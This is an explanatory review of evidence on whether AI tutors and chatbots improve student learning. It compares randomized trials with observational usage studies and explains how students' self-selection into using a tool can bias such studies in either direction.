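The interval is wide because the learning estimate rests on only 44 runs of a class during the experiment. Under a preregistered plan, the researchers excluded classes whose instructor, curriculum or exams changed meaningfully. This keeps the before-and-after comparison fair, but if building an AI tool led some instructors to rework their courses, the rule would remove more classes from one side of the comparison than the other. The estimate also includes any benefit students got from having an instructor who had just spent time thinking about where students get stuck, so a university that copied the chatbots without that work might not get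 a gain of 0.32 SD.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 math classrooms. Google and its partner Fab AI asked teachers to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all. The intention-to-treat effect was 0.258 SD (p = 0.029), which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.49. Use was far higher than at Maryland, with 69% of students engaging with the feature.

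Google's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, equates the 0.258 SD gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This conversion implies that students there typically gain only 0.15 to 0.22 SD in a year, which makes the eight-week gain look very large. The same gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. That is a good result for 12 hours of lessons, but it comes from the company that makes the product, and eight weeks is too short to show whether the gain lasts.

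### Why the results differ

| Trial | How students came to use the tool | What the comparison classes had | Outcome | Effect, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low | Supervised sessions, with chatting left to the student | Other remedial work, often with software | MAP Growth | 0.06 to 0.08 a year |
| Maryland, Liu and colleagues | Optional assistant on the course website | The same or similar courses without it | Final course grades | −0.37, or −0.29 in all courses |
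| 19 universities, Li and colleagues | Tools and activities their instructor designed | Courses whose instructors had to wait a term | Exams without AI | 0.32 |
| Sierra Leone, Google | Half of math lessons, led by a teacher | Math classes without the program | Math test | 0.26 |

Supervision matters because students rarely seek out a tutor. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* describes Stanford trials that gave young children access to an AI literacy tutor. The provider recommended using it for at least 30 minutes a week, but children working alone averaged about two minutes a week in an after-school program and a little over five in class. Adding a person to help and motivate them raised this by only one to four minutes. The children who logged on were more likely to be higher-performing already.

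Supervised sessions can get students to practice without getting them to use the tutor, as happened in Tennessee. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default in January 2026, students messaged it no more often than before. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues report a companion experiment in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. They conclude that an AI tutor can add something to ordinary practice software, but only with a structure that turns mistakes into learning. Their most encouraging results on a delayed test came when they built the AI into a sequence that students had to master, though these results were only marginally significant.

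The kind of help students ask for probably matters too. At Maryland, about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm.

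However, restrictions don't always help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave a random subset of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam. Access raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first. The students were paid for good exam results, so they had a reason to use the tutor to learn.

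Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, also found higher test scores when students had access to AI while studying an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay about it. A week later, the gain remained among students who had used it as a tutor and had faded among those who had let it write for them. The experiment randomized access to AI, but students apparently chose how to use it, so this difference doesn't establish that tutoring use causes lasting learning. Students who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic from the start, and this kind of self-selection can occur even in a randomized trial.

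Li and colleagues attribute their positive result to letting instructors design the tools, whereas other trials used standard ones. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign classes to an instructor-designed tool or a standard chatbot, and they say they had too little data to tell which kinds of tool worked best. Their university also differs from Maryland in subjects, exams and much else, so tool design may not explain the difference in results.

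### Why the gap is no measure of bias

Voluntary users often look better than we would expect from these trials. Full use of Phosphor at Dartmouth was associated with an adjusted gap of 0.71 SD, while the Tennessee program raised scores by less than 0.1 SD. Healthy-user bias may well explain part of the difference, but subtracting one figure from the other would not measure that bias, because the figures come from different programs.

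The Dartmouth figure of 0.71 compares full use with no use, and non-users may hardly have read at all. The Tennessee figure averages over all students in the program's grades, including those who had left the sessions, and compares them with students who were also doing remedial math. We would expect the Dartmouth figure to be larger even if neither study were biased.

The choice of units alone can change the reported effect substantially. Oreopoulos and Low's second-year effect is 0.084 SD when measured against the spread of scores among all students in the study schools, but 0.116 SD when measured against the spread among remedial students in the comparison grades, whose scores vary less. Dividing the second figure by the participation rate of 0.61 gives 0.19 SD. Someone estimating the size of the bias in another study could therefore use either 0.08 or 0.19 SD from this experiment as the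 figure to subtract.

The estimated bias also depends on which trial is used for comparison. Macmillan Learning's adjusted gaps of 0.11 to 0.35 SD look heavily inflated next to the Maryland trial's result but quite reasonable next to the Sierra Leone trial's. Barshay describes the Maryland trial and a nonrandomized study, both by Jing Liu. In the nonrandomized study, middle school students who solved at least two problems a week with an AI math tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. Subtracting Maryland's −0.37 SD from that gap would give a "bias" of 0.48 SD, but this figure would mostly reflect the difference between math problems chosen by a teacher and an optional assistant that few students opened.

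The comparison is closer in the 19-university trial, though it covers satisfaction instead of learning. Students who said the AI tools had improved their experience were much more willing to recommend the class than those who said the tools had made it worse (3.98 out of 5, against 2.96). But in the randomized comparison, course evaluations were no better with AI (−0.11 SD, confidence interval −0.31 to 0.10). Students who like a class may like everything in it, including the chatbot. However, the two results come from different questionnaires, and only 41% of the students answered the one about AI.

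For learning, the Tennessee data come closest to a direct test, because they allow two estimates for the same software, students and exam. The regression among students in the program gave 0.015 SD per term for each skill mastered per week. The randomized comparison gave a gain of 0.040 SD per term, and the program added 2.9 skills a week, so

0.040 / 2.9 = 0.014 SD

The close match between the regression and randomized estimates suggests little healthy-user bias in the regression, which would make sense because the sessions were compulsory and students had less control over how much they practiced. But the randomized estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about zero to 0.03. It is also based only on skills mastered on Khan Academy. If students in the other grades mastered half as many skills on Waggle or on paper, the program added only half as many skills as calculated, and the randomized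 estimate per skill doubles.

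## Can self-selection make a useful tutor look harmful?

It can, because many students open a tutor when they are stuck. If they were heading for lower grades than their classmates, they can still get lower grades even though the tutor helped them.

Medical researchers call this confounding by indication, which occurs when the reason for giving a treatment (the indication) also affects the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin, which can appear to cause heart attacks because doctors often prescribe it in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high. Antidepressants can likewise appear to cause suicidal thoughts, because doctors are more likely to prescribe them to people with more severe depression.

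### Two kinds of user in one class

At the imaginary university, suppose the 600 non-users average 68 on the exam and the tutor raises every user's score by 1.5 points. Some of the 400 users are diligent students who would have scored 74 without it. The rest are struggling students who would have scored 62. With the tutor, they get 75.5 and 63.5. The gap between users and non-users then depends on how many of each there are:

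| Diligent users | Struggling users | Users' average | Gap with non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 72.5 | +4.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 69.5 | +1.5 |
| 150 | 250 | 68.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 300 | 66.5 | −1.5 |

The gap equals the true effect only when the two groups of users are the same size, because their starting differences then cancel out. With 250 struggling users the tutor looks useless, and with 300 it looks harmful.

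Tutor use can even be associated with both higher and lower scores in the same class. Suppose 300 diligent users send the tutor 10 messages each, and 100 struggling users send 50 each. Users as a whole finish 4.5 points ahead of non-users, but heavy users finish 12 points behind light users. An analyst who looked only at the students in the usage log would find that each extra message is associated with a score 0.3 points lower.

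A mixture like this might explain why the heaviest users in Macmillan Learning's study had a smaller lead on exams than moderate users did. Very heavy use may stop helping, or the heaviest users may have included more students who couldn't do the homework alone.

### Help with hard words

The Reading Tutor, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, listens to children read aloud and helps them with difficult words. *Does Help Help?* (Chang, Beck and colleagues, 2006) analyzed the tutor's records of 360 children aged six to eight, and estimated that children already knew 66% of the words they read without help, but only 28% of the words they got help with. Comparing the two sets therefore mostly compares easy words with hard ones.

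Their model, which allowed for this difference, estimated the chance of learning an unknown word at each encounter at 8.8% with help and 8.3% without. Two years later, *Does help help?* (Beck, Chang and colleagues, 2008) compared three ways of analyzing the program's help. Help appeared to hurt in two of the analyses and to be beneficial in the third, which modeled what children already knew.

Beck and colleagues consider that third method the strongest, but the benefit Chang and colleagues found with it is tiny and depends on their model being right. Their model also predicted new readings slightly less accurately than a simpler one that ignored help. The Reading Tutor results are good evidence that the choice of analysis can reverse the sign of the estimated effect, but much weaker evidence that the help worked.

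### The proof course at Carnegie Mellon

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study at the same university, combines a randomized trial with usage data from the same students. It covered 153 students in a course on writing mathematical proofs. They used GPTutor, which had a chatbot and a feedback tool. The chatbot was instructed to give hints instead of answers, though students could press it for more. The feedback tool commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt.

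After the first midterm, the researchers randomly gave 75 students access to both parts and made the other 78 wait until after the second. Between the midterms, 59 of the 75 used GPTutor at least once. Students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework, after adjustment for earlier homework scores (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.94). On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower, after adjustment for first midterm scores (−5.60 to 0.66).

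The exam difference is not statistically significant, and the interval runs from a loss of more than five points to a gain of at most two-thirds of a point. Early access was random, so struggling students seeking help can't explain either result. However, the trial tests the chatbot and the feedback tool together, and students in both groups could use other AI tools for homework, so it measures what GPTutor added to whatever they were already using.

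Once everyone had access, students decided how much to use it. Chen and colleagues related the number of chatbot messages students sent between the second and third midterms to their scores on the third, adjusting for scores on the second, use of the feedback tool and confidence. They had measured confidence after the first midterm with four statements such as "I expect to do very well in this class." Each additional 100 messages was associated with a score 3.02 points lower (0.36 to 5.67), or about 0.2 SD. Requests for feedback on proofs were not significantly associated with scores.

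Less confident students used both parts more. Among students with the same score on the second midterm, those who were one point more confident on a seven-point scale sent 39% fewer messages and made 31% fewer feedback requests.

### Do students hand over their reasoning?

Chen and colleagues think the likely explanation is cognitive offloading: students let the chatbot supply proof steps they needed to practice themselves. In one conversation, the chatbot invites a student to check a formula, and the student asks it to do the next step instead. An AI classifier flagged 51 of the 106 chatbot users as having opened at least one session by asking for a complete answer. One student said in an interview that having the system made them "tend to forget a lot of things."

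Offloading can do harm. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, practice with unrestricted GPT-4 lowered math exam scores by 17%. But GPTutor's chatbot was more like the tutoring version in that experiment, which avoided the harm. The chatbot's mistakes could also have hurt students. It gets the mathematics wrong in both of the longer conversations that Chen and colleagues print.

The alternative is that students who were already going to do badly sent more messages. An earlier version of the study, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, shows how the estimate changes as controls are added:

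| Adjusted for | Points per 100 chatbot messages |
|---|---|
| Use of the feedback tool only | −5.6 |
| Also confidence | −4.0 |
| Also homework grades | −3.7 |
| Also the first two midterms | −3.0 |

Adding the controls removes nearly half of the apparent harm. Better controls might remove more, since four survey questions and two midterms are noisy and outdated measures of how much trouble a student is in. A student who understood the first half of the course but got lost after the second midterm would probably send the chatbot many messages and do badly on the third midterm, and none of the controls except perhaps homework would reflect the change.

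By Cinelli and Hazlett's method, such a confounder would have to explain about 19% of the remaining variation in both messages and exam scores to eliminate the association. Confidence explains only about 6% of each. A hidden trait as strong as confidence would reduce the loss from 3.0 to about 2.2 points per 100 messages, and the confidence interval would then include zero. Selection could therefore account for the whole association only if the hidden trait were much stronger than confidence, as not understanding the material on the next exam might be.

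The mediation analysis doesn't help to decide between the two explanations. It estimates how much of the link between confidence and exam scores runs through the chatbot, by multiplying two regression coefficients. A student who is one point less confident sends 20.62 more messages, and each message goes with 0.0302 fewer points:

20.62 × 0.0302 = 0.62 points

The 0.0302 points per message is the same coefficient as the earlier 3.02 points per 100 messages. If half of it comes from struggling students seeking help, then half of the 0.62 does too. The confidence interval for the product, 0.12 to 1.56, accounts for chance but not for confounding.

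The contrast between the chatbot and the feedback tool is also weaker evidence than it seems. The feedback tool requires an attempt, which may make students think, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but also changes who can use it. A student with no idea how to begin a proof has nothing to submit and can only ask the chatbot. In a February version of the study, *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026), low scores on the second midterm predicted more chatbot use even among equally confident students, but did not clearly predict more use of the feedback tool.

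That February version warned against concluding from the results that the chatbot lowers scores. The latest version also acknowledges that unmeasured differences may contribute to the results, and that its estimates do not show that the two tools have different effects. It still recommends against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. That advice may be right, but these usage data are too weak to support it.

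The final exam results weaken the case further. In the 2025 version, the path from low confidence through chatbot use to lower scores was no longer significant on the final, while greater use of the feedback tool was associated with better scores. The latest version omits the final exam, and the stated reason is that data collection ended at the third midterm because of budget constraints.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

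*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports much larger losses in a much larger sample. The study followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China for up to 30 months. The students chose their own AI tools, mostly general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and about 80% had started using one by June 2025. Six to ten months after starting, their homework scores were 18% higher and they spent about 19 minutes less on each assignment, but their scores on monthly exams without AI were 20% (1.4 SD) lower.

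Nobody assigned the tools at random. Strömberg and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing how each AI user's scores changed after they started with how scores changed over the same months among students who never used it. The method assumes that the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without AI.

The evidence for that assumption is fairly good. Before they started using AI, the future users scored only about 0.2% higher than the others, and the two groups' scores moved together. So the future users were not generally struggling students, unlike the heavy chatbot users at Carnegie Mellon. The groups also had similar family incomes, though the income data look unreliable, since they put about half of the families below 500 yuan (roughly $70) a month in a county with a GDP per person of nearly $6,000 a year.

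Even if the scores of students who adopted AI and those who didn't were parallel beforehand, something else that happened at the time of adoption could have affected the adopters' scores. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes suggests that some students may have turned to AI after their parents moved away for work, which often lowers children's grades by itself. A student who loses interest in school might also start using AI to finish homework quickly.

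Strömberg and colleagues reply that falls of 20% almost never happen without AI, as they found only five among students who weren't using it. Hardly anyone used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if family crises or lost motivation often caused falls of this size, many should have shown up among non-users then. Even if one new user in ten suffered an unrelated 20-point fall, these large shocks would explain only 2 of the 20 points. Smaller shocks are harder to rule out. If most students who took up AI were also putting in slightly less effort, that could account for a few points, but hardly for most of the loss.

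The dates of first AI use are a weaker part of the evidence. In June 2025, students reported when they had first used AI, in some cases more than two years earlier. Teachers told them to check when they had registered their accounts, but nobody verified that they had checked. Exam scores fell gradually over about the first six months after the reported date. If students tended to date their first use to around the time their grades began to slip, the decline would appear to start with AI whatever its cause.

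Demombynes calls a loss of 1.4 SD extraordinarily large by the standards of education research. It is that large partly because scores averaged over seven to nine subjects vary less than scores in one subject. In math alone, the loss is 0.84 SD, which is still a lot for students who spent two to three fewer hours a week on homework, out of more than 40 hours of study. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is an especially effective form of practice and that students may have used AI for other schoolwork too.

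Among users, the loss ranged from 5% for those who reported up to an hour of AI a week to 30% for those who reported five hours or more. We would expect this pattern if AI caused the loss, but students chose their hours, so the least motivated may also have used it most. Users who still spent as much time on homework as non-users scored about the same on exams, but self-selection could also explain this more encouraging result. These students had average grades before they started using AI, but they may have had stricter parents or known better how to study with it.

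Self-selection is a poor explanation for most of the loss in China, though the exact size is doubtful. But the study provides little evidence about tutors, because most long-term users finished their homework faster than even the fastest non-users, which suggests that they were getting answers instead of explanations.

### Which way does the bias run?

Self-selection can bias usage data in either direction, so anyone interpreting the data has to argue for a direction for each tool and each group of users. The argument should start with why people open the tool. Optional reading with quizzes, as at Dartmouth, will mostly attract students who do the reading. A chatbot available during difficult homework will attract more of the students who can't do the homework. The direction may also depend on whether a study compares users with non-users or heavy users with light users, since diligent students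 may be more likely to try a tutor while struggling students send it the most messages.

We can test this argument with earlier grades. At Carnegie Mellon, students with lower scores on the second midterm later used the chatbot more. Adjustment cut the apparent harm there, and the apparent benefit at Dartmouth, nearly in half. In both cases, unmeasured confounders probably bias the estimates in the same direction as the measured ones, but this is a presumption, and some could work the other way.

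If many users were struggling, a tutor's true effect may therefore be larger than the gap between users and non-users. But self-selection by struggling students can't explain every bad result. In the Maryland trial, courses were randomly assigned to get the assistant, and grades were still lower in the courses that had it.

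## How close do adjusted comparisons come to randomized results for the same program?

If researchers have a randomized trial of a program, they can measure the bias of an adjusted comparison directly. They estimate the program's effect as they would have without the trial, then check that estimate against the trial's result. The economist Robert LaLonde devised this test, called a within-study comparison, in 1986 for a job-training program, and researchers have since used it in schools, health and advertising. The bias they found ranges from almost none to several times the true effect.

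### Throwing away the randomization

Suppose the imaginary university runs its trial with 1,000 students and offers the tutor to a random half. Of the 500 students with an offer, 200 use it. The within-study comparison then has four steps:

1. Take the randomized result, an effect on users of 0.10 SD.
2. Set aside the 500 students without an offer. The remaining 200 users and 300 non-users are all that a university without a trial would have.
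3. Estimate the effect from these students alone. Users are 0.40 SD ahead, or 0.20 SD after adjustment for school grades.
4. Subtract the randomized effect. The bias left after adjustment is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 SD.

The test is fair only if both estimates use the same exam, describe the same people and measure the same quantity. Subtracting the intention-to-treat effect of 0.04 SD in the last step would wrongly give a bias of 0.16 SD. Many older comparisons took their non-randomized control group from another place or time, or gave it a different version of the exam. Those differences, rather than self-selection, could explain a mismatch with the trial.

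Analysts who know the trial's result may also keep changing their controls until they reproduce it. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the method in advance or letting software choose the controls.

Chance also affects both estimates. With 500 students in each half, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on users would be about 0.10 ± 0.31 SD, far too wide to detect a bias of 0.10. A convincing test therefore needs a very large trial or many smaller ones.

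### Rich data that didn't help

Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, ran both analyses on a program for employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. They randomly invited 3,300 employees to join and assigned another 1,534 to a control group that could not join. The program began with a health screening and an online questionnaire about habits, followed by activities such as tai chi or weight management classes. In the first year, 56% of the invited employees completed the screening and questionnaire.

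These participants were already different. In the 13 months before the program, their medical care had cost $115 a month less than that of invited employees who didn't take part. They were also more likely to have run in a local race. After the first year, the two methods gave these results:

| Outcome | Participants against non-participants, adjusted | Randomized estimate of the effect on participants |
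|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$104 | +$52 |
| Took part in a local running event | +2.4 percentage points | −1.1 percentage points |
| Campus gym visits | +2.2 | +0.8 |

None of the randomized estimates is clearly different from zero. In the adjusted comparison, the program would have appeared to save $104 a month per participant, which is outside even the 99% confidence interval of the randomized estimate.

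The adjustment was thorough by the usual standards. Software picked the controls from a long list that included each employee's age, sex, salary, earlier spending and survey answers about health, and combinations of these. Without any controls, participants spent $138 a month less than non-participants. If the randomized estimate is right, the bias was about $190 before adjustment and $156 after it, so the controls removed less than a fifth. One possible reason is that employees who fall ill in the autumn run up medical bills and skip the screening, and last year's bills don't predict this.

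The adjusted estimate also agreed with those of earlier observational studies of wellness programs. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier studies had a similar bias.

Advertising researchers have far more data about each person. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analyzed 663 ad experiments on Facebook, whose owner, Meta, employs Moakler. Each experiment randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a control group that never saw the ad and a test group that could see it. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw it. For the observational estimate, the researchers dropped the control group and compared people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't.

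They adjusted for more than 5,000 variables, including age, interests, recent activity on Facebook and earlier purchases from the advertiser. They also had Facebook's own prediction of how likely each person was to respond to the ad. One method compared people with similar propensity scores. The other, double machine learning, also predicted each person's outcome. The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which the ad raised the rate of an action among people who saw it:

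| Type of action | Randomized | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to the cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method overstated the median effect on final steps nearly fivefold. To see an ad, a person has to be on Facebook during the campaign, and people who are online a lot that month also tend to shop online more. The ad then has to win an auction that favors people Facebook expects to respond. The researchers had measured most of their variables before the campaign began, and Facebook doesn't usually keep the details of each auction. So the 5,000 variables described people in great detail but left out much of why one person saw the ad and another didn't.

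Gordon and colleagues think this is a problem more with the data than with the statistical models. An earlier study of 15 Facebook campaigns, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018), supports this view. For some campaigns, eliminating the bias would have required missing information that explained more than all the recorded variables combined. Most of the errors in that study overstated the ads' effects, but some understated them.

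Facebook users don't choose to see an ad the way students choose to open a tutor, but time online affects both ad exposure and tutor use. The errors also look large partly because ads have tiny effects. If 40 in 10,000 people would buy a product anyway, a 5% lift means 2 extra buyers and a 24% lift means about 10. That error can arise if people who saw the ad would have included just 8 more buyers per 10,000 than people who didn't, even without the ad.

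### Asking people what they prefer

Adjustment worked much better in an experiment that recorded why people might choose one option over another. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, gave 445 psychology students a set of tests and questionnaires, then randomly divided them into two groups. They randomly assigned the 235 students in the first group to 15 minutes of training in either mathematics or vocabulary. The 210 students in the second group chose for themselves, and 62% picked vocabulary. Students from both groups attended the same sessions and took the same test covering both subjects, so the groups differed only in how each student's training was chosen.

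The table shows how many more points students scored in a subject if they had trained in it instead of the other one:

| Estimate | Mathematics (out of 18) | Vocabulary (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized students | 4.01 | 8.25 |
| Students who chose, no adjustment | 5.01 | 9.00 |
| Students who chose, adjusted for sex, age, marital status and race | 4.84 | 8.77 |
| Students who chose, adjusted for the full set of measures | 3.85 | 8.21 |

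A regression that used the full set of variables removed 84% of the bias in mathematics and 94% in vocabulary. Propensity scores based on only the four demographic variables removed 17% and 30%, and one version of that analysis made the mathematics estimate slightly worse. These propensity scores still passed the usual balance checks, because the checks covered only the demographic variables.

Earlier test scores alone might not have been enough either. Students' scores on a mathematics test before the training had a correlation of only 0.09 with their choice, compared with 0.36 for liking mathematics and 0.39 for preferring literature to mathematics. A student could be good at algebra and still not want to spend 15 minutes on it. These preferences also correlated with the final test scores, so they were confounders that a transcript would not have shown.

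The percentages are less precise than they look. The unadjusted estimates were off by 1.00 and 0.75 points, but each difference has a standard error of roughly 0.65, so much of the apparent bias that adjustment removed may have been chance.

The setting also made adjustment easy. Students chose once, soon after filling in the questionnaires, and almost nobody dropped out of the 15-minute session. Both options were lessons, so even the least diligent students were taught something. In a comment published with the study, the statisticians Little, Long and Lin agree that adjustment can reduce selection bias but describe the experiment as more of a classroom exercise than a test of a real program.

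### Programs that schools choose

The strongest case for relying on earlier test scores comes from real programs in English primary schools. *Lurking inferential monsters?* (Weidmann and Miratrix, 2019) used 14 randomized trials of programs including chess lessons, free breakfasts and online math tutoring. Nearly all English pupils take national tests in math, reading and writing at the end of primary school, so the researchers had the same outcome measures for schools inside and outside the trials.

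They could also simplify the comparison. The randomized and observational estimates use the same treated schools, whose scores cancel out when one estimate is subtracted from the other:

bias = (treated − matched schools) − (treated − control schools) = control schools − matched schools

The control schools joined the trial but didn't get the program, and the matched schools are similar ones that never joined. Neither group had the program, so if matching works, their scores should differ only by chance.

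Weidmann and Miratrix matched schools on pupils' test results from four years earlier, the school's own results and recent progress, inspection ratings, budgets, poverty and neighborhood crime. In most of the trials, a school typically had more than 1,000 potential matches. Before matching, the control schools scored 0.15 SD lower than other schools on average. Schools with weaker results had signed up, so a simple comparison would have made the programs look harmful. After matching, the average difference over 42 estimates, three for each program, was −0.01 SD. Once the researchers allowed for chance, the typical bias was 0.03 SD in either direction and none was above 0.11 SD.

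Schools' reasons for signing up probably explain much of this success. These programs were meant to raise achievement, so schools with poor results had more reason to join, and the national data cover those results in detail. A pupil's diligence or free time has little influence on whether the school signs up. A school's average result is also much less noisy than one pupil's grade.

A bias of 0.03 SD is small next to the 0.26 SD effect in Sierra Leone, but it would be half of the 0.06 SD effect that Oreopoulos and Low found over two years in Tennessee. The programs also took up little teaching time, and most lasted less than a year. The test covers schools that volunteer for a trial, which may differ from schools that simply buy a program. Weidmann and Miratrix expect the two groups to be similar because 13 of the 14 trials promised that every school would eventually get the program or a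 lighter version of it.

Their review of earlier within-study comparisons suggests that adjustment can also work when individuals choose whether to take part. In studies of charter and magnet schools, where families decide whether to apply, the bias was almost always below 0.1 SD. One comparison based on a class-size experiment in Tennessee had no earlier test scores to adjust for, and its average bias was 0.17 SD, so adjusting for earlier scores seems to matter a lot. But families usually choose a school once, on a clear date, and attendance is compulsory afterwards, whereas students decide whether to use an optional tutor every time they sit down to work.

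Sims, Anders and colleagues, including Weidmann, suggest that quasi-experiments may often suit education decisions better than trials, because they can be more precise at lower cost and their risk of bias is moderate. The English results support this fairly well for programs that schools adopt.

### Little bias on average, a lot in single studies

Bias can average close to zero even when individual estimates have large errors in both directions. Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, collected 44 randomized trials of development programs in which only some eligible people took part, so they could compare participants with non-participants in the same data that produced the randomized result. They used automated methods so that nobody could tune the estimates to match the trials.

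With double machine learning, the average bias was −0.047 SD, which chance could explain. But the bias varied between programs with a standard deviation of 0.161 SD, so the usual 95% confidence intervals around the observational estimates contained the trial's result only 70% of the time. To allow for this bias, an analyst has to add about 0.32 SD on either side of the estimate, however many people are in the data.

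If the bias in studies of AI tutors varied in the same way, it would fall between about −0.37 and 0.28 SD in 95% of studies. Macmillan Learning's two smaller adjusted gaps, 0.11 and 0.23 SD, could then easily be due entirely to bias, but its gaps of 0.34 and 0.35 SD would be harder to explain that way. This range is only a rough guide, since development programs differ from homework platforms in who joins and why, but it is a more realistic allowance for error than a confidence interval, which accounts only for chance.

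### AI feedback for trainee tutors

Randomized data on optional AI tools are rare, but Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) report both randomized and adjusted estimates in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*. They studied 885 college students who were training to be tutors through short online lessons on topics such as giving effective praise. For each lesson, they randomly assigned trainees to a version with or without optional AI feedback on one written answer. Everyone got ordinary feedback later in the lesson.

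Trainees who received AI feedback scored 0.10 SD higher on the test at the end of the lesson than everyone else (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.19). But having the feedback available was associated with scores 0.08 SD lower (−0.17 to 0.01). By the counts in the paper's table, trainees received AI feedback in about 34% of the lessons that offered it, although the text implies about twice that share. Dividing by 0.34 gives a randomized effect on users of

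−0.08 / 0.34 = −0.24 SD

with an interval from about −0.50 to 0.03. Taken at face value, the comparison of users with everyone else was off by about a third of an SD and had the wrong sign.

However, the randomized estimate isn't reliable enough to serve as a benchmark. For some lessons, the researchers gave everyone access for a period, so trainees with and without access may have taken the lesson at different times. In the lesson on reacting to errors, 574 completions were by trainees with access and only 94 by trainees without it, and the average score was about 14 points out of 100 lower with access. In the other six lessons, the average with access ranged from about half a point lower to nearly 9 points higher. The negative estimate seems to come mainly from the one lesson with badly unequal groups. The AI feedback also failed on 15.7% of requests, which may have annoyed some trainees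 who requested it.

The control group provides better evidence of healthy-user bias. Thomas and colleagues used trainees' behavior, such as the number of questions they attempted and the length of their answers, to predict how often each would ask for AI feedback. In the control group, which had no access to the feedback, trainees predicted to ask more often scored slightly higher on the final test, by 0.06 SD for each SD of predicted requests (0.00 to 0.12). Similarly, in the Coronary Drug Project, patients who took their placebo carefully did better than those who did not.

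The researchers also used this prediction to adjust for self-selection. After adjustment, feedback had statistically significant benefits of 0.33 and 0.28 SD in two of the seven lessons, while the other estimates ranged from −0.15 to 0.20 SD. Across all lessons, trainees who were more likely to ask for feedback did not benefit significantly more from having access to it.

The adjustment is also weak because it uses behavior recorded during the training. AI feedback prompts trainees to retry a question up to three times, so it can change their number of attempts, which is meant to show what they were like beforehand. The paper's title is therefore too confident. The data are compatible with either a small benefit or no benefit for people who choose the feedback.

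### Do optional AI tutors meet the conditions?

The successful adjustments used good data, collected beforehand, on why people made their choices. Adjusting for an earlier measure of the outcome helped in the English schools, but adjusting for past medical spending in Illinois or past purchases on Facebook was not enough. Past spending and purchases are weak predictors of who will fall ill or go shopping next month. Test scores are more stable, so an earlier score predicts a later one in the same subject much better.

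Studies of optional tutors can meet this last condition, as Dange and colleagues did by using earlier scores from the same physics course. High school grades are less closely related to the outcome because they average many subjects and are at least several months old.

There is a much bigger gap in the data on why students use a tutor, because studies of tutors have seldom measured motivation or free time. Shadish and colleagues' results suggest that giving students a short questionnaire before the tutor becomes available would be an inexpensive improvement. It could ask how much they like the subject, how many hours they expect to study, whether they have a job and how they feel about using AI, but it would still miss changes during the term.

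This makes the small biases in English schools a poor guide to comparisons of individual tutor users with non-users. The Illinois program is a closer match, because each person chose whether to make an effort, and those who did already had healthier habits. Adjusting for earlier exam scores would probably remove more of the bias in a tutor study than adjusting for earlier medical bills did in Illinois, but there is no good reason to expect that it would remove nearly all the bias.

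Researchers can come closer to the English case by comparing whole courses or schools. When a university puts a tutor in some courses and not others, they can compare all the students in the two groups of courses, including those who never open the tutor, as the Center for Education Policy Research did for DreamBox in Maryland. A student's diligence can't affect this comparison unless it influences which course she takes. Instructors who adopt a tutor may still be better or more enthusiastic teachers, so researchers also need results from those instructors' earlier classes.

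## Which study designs can separate the tool from its users when use stays voluntary?

Researchers can remove the users' head start and still let students choose whether to use a tool. They can randomize who gets access, or only who gets a reminder. If they can't randomize, they can compare each student with herself at other times, or try to reconstruct how she was doing when she asked for help, but both methods need much stronger assumptions.

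### Four weeks of random access

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Medly, an AI tutor that sets and marks exam-style science questions. In English secondary schools, 929 students took a pre-test on a topic they had already covered in class. Software then randomly assigned each student to about 30 minutes a week of either Medly or ordinary revision. After four weeks, the Medly group scored 2.6 marks higher out of 35, or 0.33 SD (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48).

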